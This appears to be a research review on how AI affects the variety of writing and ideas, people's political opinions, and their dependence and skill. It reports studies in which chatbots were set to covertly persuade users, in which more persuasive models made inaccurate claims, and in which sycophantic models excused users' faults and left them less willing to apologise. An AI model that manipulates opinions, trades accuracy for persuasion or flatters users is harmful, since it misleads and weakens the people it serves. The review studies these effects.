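Other results suggest what developers could change. Letting models draw on retrieved web pages increased variety considerably, though Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate those pages. Larger models produced less varied output than smaller ones. On topics specific to a country, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language version for five of eight countries, and the reverse was true for none. The researchers asked all their questions in English, so we can't tell from these results what someone asking in Korean or Portuguese would learn.

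They also applied the average-similarity method of Jiang and colleagues to the same responses. The general increase in variety mostly disappeared, as did the differences between large and small models. A researcher using only that method could have concluded that little had changed.

### What people produce with help from AI

The studies of models do not measure what happens when people use the answers. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the AI-assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among less creative writers. But those stories were more similar to each other than stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser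 compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI while the public gets a narrower range of stories.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Lee and Chung's experiments. Participants had been randomly assigned to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT, and each submitted one idea. The original analysis assessed the ideas one at a time and favoured ChatGPT. Meincke and colleagues instead compared the ideas with one another.

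In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today reports that the ideas of people working without AI were all unique. The size of the effect may be out of date, because the experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Axios (2025), in *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap*, reported that GPT-4's ideas were already more varied than GPT-3.5's, though still far less varied than people's. Participants who used web searches produced the most unique concepts, which fits the advantage Wright and colleagues found for search.

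Exposure to AI can also increase variety. In an experiment with more than 800 participants from over 40 countries, people read example ideas and then came up with one of their own. Some examples came from ChatGPT and others from earlier participants. When people saw many AI examples, their individual ideas were no more creative, but the collection of ideas became more varied and changed faster. A small number of AI examples had no such effect.

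Two differences in design may explain why this result points the other way. People in the brainstorming experiments could submit something the chatbot had written, whereas these participants only saw AI ideas as examples. In addition, the comparison group here saw ideas from earlier participants instead of working alone. People who build on each other's ideas may converge without any AI, and a chatbot's ideas could then bring in something new. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that how people and AI work together determines whether variety suffers.

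Many people ask AI to improve a text they have already written. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts written by people. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing. The variance in these scores fell by 21% to 50% after polishing, depending on the type of text and the model.

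The rewriting appeared to preserve the content, since 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between opposite statements, although they used a different embedding model. The loss of style also made it harder to infer authors' personal characteristics from their writing. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that computer models became six percentage points less accurate at this on average. This may help protect privacy, but it may also make it harder for psychologists to find signs of depression in a person's writing.

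The same researchers looked for this effect outside the laboratory, in nearly 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 until 2023 or 2024. The variance in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. Among the abstracts, it had already been falling, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated ChatGPT's effect. The researchers accounted for the earlier trend and found that the decline became steeper after the release.

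They also tested whether months with more AI-written text tended to precede months with less variance. This was true for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. This kind of test shows whether one series helps predict another, not whether one causes the other. The Reddit result is particularly fragile because the test used delays of up to 20 months on only 83 months of data.

People wrote some of these texts alone and some with AI, and AI wrote others entirely, so the decline does not show that anyone's unaided writing has changed. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* adds that some standardisation is useful, because shared conventions make writing clearer. The Kaggle contests also suggest that style can become less varied without ideas becoming less varied.

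### Signs of change in what people say unaided

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review covering language, perspective and reasoning, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that the effects go beyond assisted writing. Models learn to produce likely continuations of text, which favours common ways of expressing things, and their users may then absorb those patterns. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, reports that a version of the review appeared in a journal as an opinion paper in March 2026.

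Much of the experimental evidence in the review was collected while people were using AI. In one study, when Indian participants wrote with AI about subjects such as food, their essays became more like those of Americans. This does not show how they would have written a week later without AI. According to the review, studies that follow people over time are lacking.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change*, the study of unscripted speech, largely avoids this problem. It draws on 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology. For each podcast, the researchers took the same number of episodes from before and after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. They counted words that AI models are known to overuse, such as "surpass", "boast" and "delve".

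Of the 20 such words that occurred, 14 became more common and six became less common. Their use rose by a weighted average of roughly 23%. Use of their synonyms rose by only about 3%, which was not statistically significant, so people had not just begun to talk more about the things these words describe. But only five of the individual increases were statistically significant, and one of those words, "align", may have spread because people were discussing AI alignment. "Delve", the most notorious of the words, did not rise significantly, and "realm" and "crucial" became less common.

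The mix of podcasts may also have contributed. The researchers matched the number of episodes, but episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast became longer, and its share of all the words rose from about 21% to 31%. If its guests use more formal language than those of other podcasts, some of the listed words would have become more common without anyone changing how they speak.

The podcast study comes closest to measuring unaided behaviour. It shows that speakers as a group used more of the words typical of AI models, but it does not compare the speakers with one another, so it does not measure homogenisation. If only a few of them picked up "surpass", the group's vocabulary could have become more varied.

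The researchers say that stronger evidence that AI caused the increase would require following the same speakers for years, recording how much AI-written language they encounter and how their word choice changes. Such a study would also have to account for people later reversing those changes. In abstracts of medical papers, "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025, possibly because writers had noticed that it made them sound like a chatbot.

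## Measuring changes in people's opinions

People can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without adopting the views it expresses, or the reverse. To study opinions, researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, then compare those who used an AI system with those who did not. Most of these studies report how far the average opinion moved, not whether people's opinions became more similar.

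### Shift, convergence and polarisation

An opinion shift is a change in the average opinion. Opinions converge when their spread, measured here by the standard deviation, falls. They polarise when the gap between groups, such as the supporters of two parties, widens. Suppose three members of party A and three members of party B rate a policy from 0 to 100. The table shows their ratings before they use an AI system and four possible sets of ratings afterwards.

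| | Party A | Party B | Average | Spread | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 30, 40 | 60, 70, 80 | 50 | 21.6 | 40 |
| Shift | 30, 40, 50 | 70, 80, 90 | 60 | 21.6 | 40 |
| Convergence | 35, 40, 45 | 55, 60, 65 | 50 | 10.8 | 20 |
| Polarisation | 10, 20, 30 | 70, 80, 90 | 50 | 31.1 | 60 |
| Polarisation, with agreement inside each party | 27, 28, 29 | 71, 72, 73 | 50 | 22.0 | 44 |

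As in the earlier example of a small, repeated pull, the average does not show convergence, and it does not show polarisation either. Someone who looked only at the average and the spread would also miss the shift in the last row, where both measures hardly change although the parties have moved apart and almost all disagreement within each party has disappeared.

How people's opinions change depends partly on the direction in which the AI pushes them. An assistant that favours the same side with everyone will tend to shift opinions towards that side. One that argues against whatever each user believes will tend to bring opinions closer together, while one that agrees with each user may leave them where they are or push them further apart.

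### Asking at the right time

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had set to argue one side. Because the assistant had helped write some of the posts, the researchers also surveyed participants' opinions after the task. They delayed the main question so that participants would be less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

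Measuring AI's effect on opinions requires a control group because people's answers also change for other reasons. The news can change their minds between two surveys, and answers also vary by chance. Someone who carelessly answers 95 out of 100 will probably give a lower answer next time, even if nothing has persuaded them. If a chatbot argues against each person's first answer, this drift towards the middle looks like persuasion. The chatbot did this for most participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), and the paper warns that its before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion.

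Researchers also need to survey participants again weeks later, because people may forget an argument or hear a good reply to it. Some people drop out before the second survey, and those who return may remember what the first one was about. When Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) followed up the participants in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* after at least four weeks, they presented the survey as an unrelated study. They reached 1,627 of the original 1,983 people and found no evidence that the dropout rate differed between experimental groups.

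### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3 to build a writing assistant that, like the predictive text in an email program, suggested how the text might continue when a writer paused. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people who used the assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

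Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others reported two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who saw suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had a weaker effect on a third group. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested words, but this result is less secure than the main comparison because participants chose whether to accept suggestions.

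The second experiment, with 1,097 people, is stronger evidence because the researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not. Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

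By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found, in two studies with 3,208 people, that a warning did help people resist a chatbot's persuasion. One possible reason is that people can easily recognise a chatbot's argument as someone else's, whereas a suggestion appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence.

These experiments show that an assistant can change its users' opinions without their noticing, at least for a few minutes. They did not test whether the change lasts. They also don't show how much the assistants people actually use have this effect, because the researchers deliberately made theirs one-sided. When a participant argued strongly for one view, Jakesch and colleagues' model began to argue for it too, so they inserted a hidden instruction before the participant's latest sentence to restore the model's intended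 slant.

### Asking an ordinary question

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested a situation closer to everyday AI use. Their 1,912 US participants read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account. Others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for either a plain summary or one with a liberal or conservative framing. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

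The average opinion score was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's plain summaries, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Higher scores are more liberal. A randomly chosen reader of the AI summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The liberal framing had about twice the effect of the plain summaries, and the conservative framing moved the average to 3.36. The comparison doesn't show whether Wikipedia's or GPT-4o's account was fairer.

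The results by political group are more informative about variety of opinion. The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by nearly the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, so the groups shifted without converging. The conservative summaries moved conservatives by 0.17 points but had no significant effect on moderates or liberals, so they probably widened the gap between the groups a little. The plain summaries had no significant effect within any one group. The smaller group sizes could explain this, but the researchers' further analysis moderately favoured no effect.

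Shu and colleagues measured opinions right after people read the summaries, and they deliberately chose obscure events. Karell says in Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that well-known events, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have shown no effect because people already hold firm views about them.

Most political use of chatbots consists of practical requests. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and classified 3.9% as political, under a broad definition that includes help with government forms. People asked for information, drafted texts and worked through documents far more often than they stated opinions. These users had agreed to release their conversations or chosen to share them, so the percentage may differ for users in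 general.

Zu also shows why chat logs are a poor substitute for surveys. After the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump, political messages from American users became more opinionated and more ideologically extreme. This does not establish that Americans had polarised, because most political messages express no position, and an event can change who speaks up without changing what anyone believes.

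Asking a chatbot about politics can also change people's beliefs for the good, by making them more accurate. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, surveyed 2,499 people and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used conversational AI for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, they then found that talking with an AI strengthened belief in true statements and weakened belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did.

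### Chatbots built to persuade

The largest effects come from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, people moved 9.4 points towards the AI's position on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had disagreed with it at the start moved 15.2 points. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

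The same month, *Nature* published an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that preferences moved 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and that about a third of the change remained a month later. Opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved more than supporters. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and chatbots in similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved participants by about 10 points. These points measure degrees of preference and do not translate directly into votes.

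In the *Science* study, tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Giving more facts and evidence helped most, but instructing models to do this made the most persuasive ones less accurate. Later training also had a large effect. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its claims were inaccurate considerably more often. The researchers estimated that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add slightly less than 3.5 points. A routine update can therefore change how strongly a chatbot moves opinions, even if the developer doesn't measure the effect.

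Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict changes in belief, instead of the ratings predicted in preference training. They used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and a small model using the reward model matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with the AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If reading is nearly as persuasive as talking, AI-written text that others publish could also affect people who never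 use a chatbot.

Both December studies differed greatly from ordinary use. Researchers told the chatbots to argue for one side, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. The writing assistants offered help in a familiar form but had an artificial bias. Shu and colleagues' plain summaries, which had neither an artificial bias nor an instruction to persuade, had one of the smallest effects.

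### When the chatbot gives way

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the chatbot's position as well as the person's. Their 266 participants considered controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. Some debated a chatbot that had taken a position, and others read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards that of the person it was talking to. When the chatbot had personal information about the participant, both positions moved more.

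A sample of 266 people in three groups could easily miss a shift of a few points, so this result does not refute the larger experiments. It does reveal a chatbot's tendency to give way to its users, which those experiments suppressed by telling the chatbot which side to take. An assistant with this tendency is unlikely to make a population's opinions converge, since it repeats each person's own view back to them. The danger is instead that people become more certain of what they already think.

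Kim and colleagues found that chatbots can also improve how people regard their political opponents. Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The comparison group talked with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, a setup the researchers treat as normal for political discussion.

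When the chatbot came from the other party but agreed with the participant, the difference in warmth towards the two parties fell by 11%, and the perceived difference between the parties' views on the issue fell by 19%. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced these differences by 7% and 9%, mainly because participants felt less warm towards their own party and further from its views. Some people would not consider that an improvement.

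Participants' own positions did not change, so the parties were no closer on the issues. Nearly all the effects had disappeared by the follow-up, except that people who had heard disagreement from their own side still saw themselves as further from their party. Participants also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, although the quality of discussion was as good or better. Preference training based on immediate satisfaction would therefore tend to favour the chatbot that agreed with people over the one that softened their view of opponents.

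### The case against lasting mass persuasion

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (May 2026), the political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues argue that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are likely to be exaggerated. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, AI to reinforce existing habits more than change them, and lasting, large-scale change in public opinion to remain difficult. They expect larger effects elsewhere: AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to monitor people and produce content, and governments that control its development may build their preferred narratives into it.

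Much of the evidence supports them. Political conversations are a small share of the total in Zu's data, and the persuasive effects fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effects of both AI and human persuaders decayed substantially within months, and that an effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. It adds that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Reach also limits campaigns that use chatbots. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods currently scale better.

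The argument is weaker for unintended influence. A campaign has to win people's attention, whereas an assistant already has it when someone asks about a strike or drafts a post. People in the summary and writing experiments were influenced by political arguments they hadn't sought out. Competing campaigns may also cancel each other out, but assistants' biases may not, because models from different companies often give similar answers. And as Jakesch and colleagues point out, other people read what users write with an assistant, and experiments on isolated individuals don't measure the effect on those readers.

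Whether small effects build up depends on how often they recur and how quickly they fade. Suppose each use moves an opinion by $e$ points and a fraction $r$ of any accumulated effect survives until the next use. After many uses, the total approaches

$$\frac{e}{1-r}$$

If each use moves an opinion by one point, and a third of the effect remains after a month, as in the *Nature* study, someone exposed once a month would end up 1.5 points from where they began, and someone exposed once a week about 4.5 points. Daily exposure would produce a shift of about 28 points, which is hard to believe. People would probably stop responding to the same slant long before then, or hear objections to it.

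The formula also assumes that the effect fades at a constant rate. If two-thirds of it disappears within days and the rest is permanent, the effects of even monthly exposure could keep adding up. Researchers cannot distinguish this pattern from a constant fade with a single follow-up after a month, because a third of the effect remains in both cases. They would need at least two follow-ups and an experiment that repeats the exposure.

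Some evidence suggests that repeated exposure matters, but it comes from a very different task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, each time seeing a biased AI's answer afterward. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Interacting with the AI made them more biased. But most people have no stake in whether a set of faces looks sad, and they may defend a view on the death penalty much harder.

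There is therefore a fairly strong case that chatbots will not let campaigns change public opinion at will. It is much less clear how far opinions might shift because of a slight slant in the answers that millions of people get to ordinary questions every week. Karell says such effects might accumulate over many uses, but that this needs further research.

### What is known about convergence

The persuasion experiments mainly report average changes in opinion, which alone don't show that AI makes people think alike. They do offer a clue about the spread of opinions, though. Suppose half of a population starts at 30 and half at 70, and a chatbot argues for the higher end. If the first half moves by 15.2 points and the average by 9.4, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, the second half must move by only 3.6. The average rises from 50 to 59.4, and the gap between the halves narrows from 40 points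 to about 28.

So a chatbot that pushes everyone in one direction can cause convergence along with a shift. Part of this narrowing may come from the measurement scale, since someone already at 95 has little room to move up. The narrowing also depends on the chatbot having a fixed position. Shu and colleagues' liberal summaries moved all groups about equally, Kim and colleagues found no change in people's own positions, and in *Beyond One-Way Influence* most of the convergence came from the chatbot changing its position. Together, these experiments show that AI can shift opinions, sometimes for at least a month, but not that ordinary use is making a population's opinions more alike.

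Detecting a convergence of opinions takes more participants than detecting a shift in the average. With about 480 people in each group, as in the experiment on historical summaries, a 5% fall in the standard deviation of opinions would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,000 people per group if opinions roughly follow a bell curve. Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment had 29,560 participants, and its first round of conversations covered only ten issues. Researchers could probably use its public replication materials to measure how much a chatbot that argues one side narrows the spread of opinions. To measure the effect of ordinary assistants, they would have to give them to some people and not others for months, then survey everyone while no one is using the assistant, and report the spread of opinions and the gaps between groups as well as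 the average.

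## Measuring dependence, loss of skill and loss of agency

People may not know whether they could still do their work without AI. The best time to look for dependence is when the AI is unavailable, because that is when it can be distinguished from reliance alone. Suppose two accountants rely on an assistant for every tax return, and it goes offline for a day. One works more slowly, which isn't dependence. The other depends on the assistant, because without it she gets stuck or gives up on returns that she could have finished.

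*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, distinguishes dependence from ordinary use in much the same way. At the lowest level of its scale, AI is one tool among many and the person functions normally without it. At the second level, the person feels uncomfortable without it but still functions. At the third, the person has difficulty functioning without it, and at the highest, the person can't get through the day without it.

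Loss of agency is different from loss of skill, and happens when people stop making judgements and decisions that reflect their own values. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who switches to GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars without losing any agency. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to end a relationship may lose agency but no skill. Most of the experiments below measure failure to learn rather than loss of skill.

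Researchers have four main instruments for detecting these changes:

| Instrument | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report scales | Felt need for the AI, distress without it | Losses that people have not noticed |
| Usage records | How often, how long and for what people use AI | What they could have done alone |
| Tests after AI is withdrawn | Performance and effort without AI | Whether the effect lasts, and whether the skill matters |
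| Classified conversation logs | What people write to the AI | What they leave unsaid or do afterwards |

### Practice with AI, exam without it

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

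The researchers divided the classrooms into three groups, which differed only in what students could use during the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but with extra instructions. These included the correct solution and common student mistakes, and told the model to give hints instead of answers.

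The table shows the scores out of 100, obtained by adding each estimated effect to the average for the textbook group.

| Group | Practice, with AI if available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and had no significant effect on exam scores. Its true effect on the exam could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about three points to a gain of two.

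A developer who saw only the practice scores would correctly prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base. But the developer might also conclude from those scores that students learned more with GPT Base than with textbooks, when they learned less.

Bastani and colleagues think the explanation is more likely that students used GPT Base as a crutch than that its mistakes misled them. The message students sent it most often was "What is the answer?" GPT Base gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time, but the students who used it did not do significantly worse on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong. If its mistakes had been the cause, more accurate models would have solved the problem by now.

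A questionnaire would have missed the harm, because students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, does not show how long the harm lasted, because each exam came straight after the practice.

### Ability and willingness

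An exam score does not show whether a student tried and failed or gave up. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes in three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants in the AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of reduced persistence.

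| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before the AI became available. They also gave the control group a sidebar that later disappeared, in case losing a sidebar was itself distracting. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping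 was no longer statistically significant.

In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had started with similar scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for answers may already be less motivated.

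Skipping is also a limited measure of persistence because participants had little reason to struggle through three more problems. They received the same payment however many they solved. People might persist longer if their job or an exam grade were at stake.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people whose work does depend on such skills. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write all the code. This group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. They also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant. The largest gap was in finding errors, the skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The control group had met more errors during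 the tasks and had to fix them without the assistant.

In the first pilot study for this experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use AI on the final problems, but the pilots suggest that a request alone may not be enough to prevent it.

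### Why counting use is not enough

The screen recordings also showed how differently people used the same assistant. Four programmers had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. These groups are far too small for the scores to mean much by themselves. Still, a company that counted requests for code would find little difference between the two groups.

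*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, likewise separates how often people use AI from how they use it. Participants used the AI more when it was made cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

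A great advantage of usage records is that they can cover years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in a person's practice record were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who had belonged to teams at elite competitions. Among recent users who reached one of these competitions, a shift towards AI use was associated with better performance without AI. The competitions forbid AI, so they may select people who used it in ways that helped them learn, and the results therefore do not show that AI is harmless for talented people.

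*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a gap between two kinds of evidence. Companies' records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people acquire new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper says that neither kind of evidence could settle whether AI is already eroding learning across society, and it does not claim that this is happening.

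### Tutors that help and tutors that do not

GPT Tutor did not improve exam results in Turkey, but other AI help has improved learning. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a university physics course in which an AI tutor designed by researchers outperformed active learning in class. It also cites a study in which students learned about as much from hints written by ChatGPT as from those written by people.

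*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI and approved the vast majority of its draft messages without changes. The researchers caution that measuring longer-term learning would take a different kind of study.

Such results are hard to compare. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys experiments from 2023 to 2026. One tested five weeks of AI feedback on physics homework at a Chinese high school, and another tested English practice with a chatbot among 759 secondary school students in Nigeria. When trials differ this much in subject and setting, comparing their results does not show which feature of a tutor makes it work.

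Averages can also hide who benefits. In Turkey, AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice but not in the exam.

The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions. This is weak evidence that effects stay constant, because the longer studies may have used different tools, students and tests. Following the same students over time would be more informative.

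### Asking people how much they need a chatbot

Tests measure skills better than feelings, so researchers mostly have to ask people whether they have become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in a four-week trial run by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

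The dependence scale ran from 1 to 5 and measured how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. A second scale measured compulsive use with harmful consequences. Average dependence was low, at 1.45, when the researchers first measured it, after a week of use.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so loneliness may have led people to talk longer. The researchers adjusted for earlier scores, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

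The random assignment allows stronger conclusions about the chatbot's design, but adjusting for daily use weakens them. Both voice groups reported less dependence than the text group after this adjustment. However, the type of chatbot itself affected daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes for text and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Five minutes a day was therefore above average for text but below average for the engaging voice, so comparing people with equal use means comparing different kinds of people.

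Longer daily chatbot use was more strongly linked to emotional dependence among people who discussed impersonal topics than among those who could choose their topics. This suggests that emotional dependence can develop without intimate conversations. Fang and colleagues propose that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, though they did not test this.

Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks and participants socialised a little less, but holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

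### Chatbots that agree too much

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models for it. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

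The researchers, whose study later appeared in *Science*, then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a less agreeable one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the chatbot's responses higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

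The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this trust and willingness to return. That is a sign of future reliance, not dependence as defined here, because the experiment did not test whether people had become less able or willing to handle a conflict alone. The result still matters because preference training would reward the chatbot that left people less inclined to apologise.

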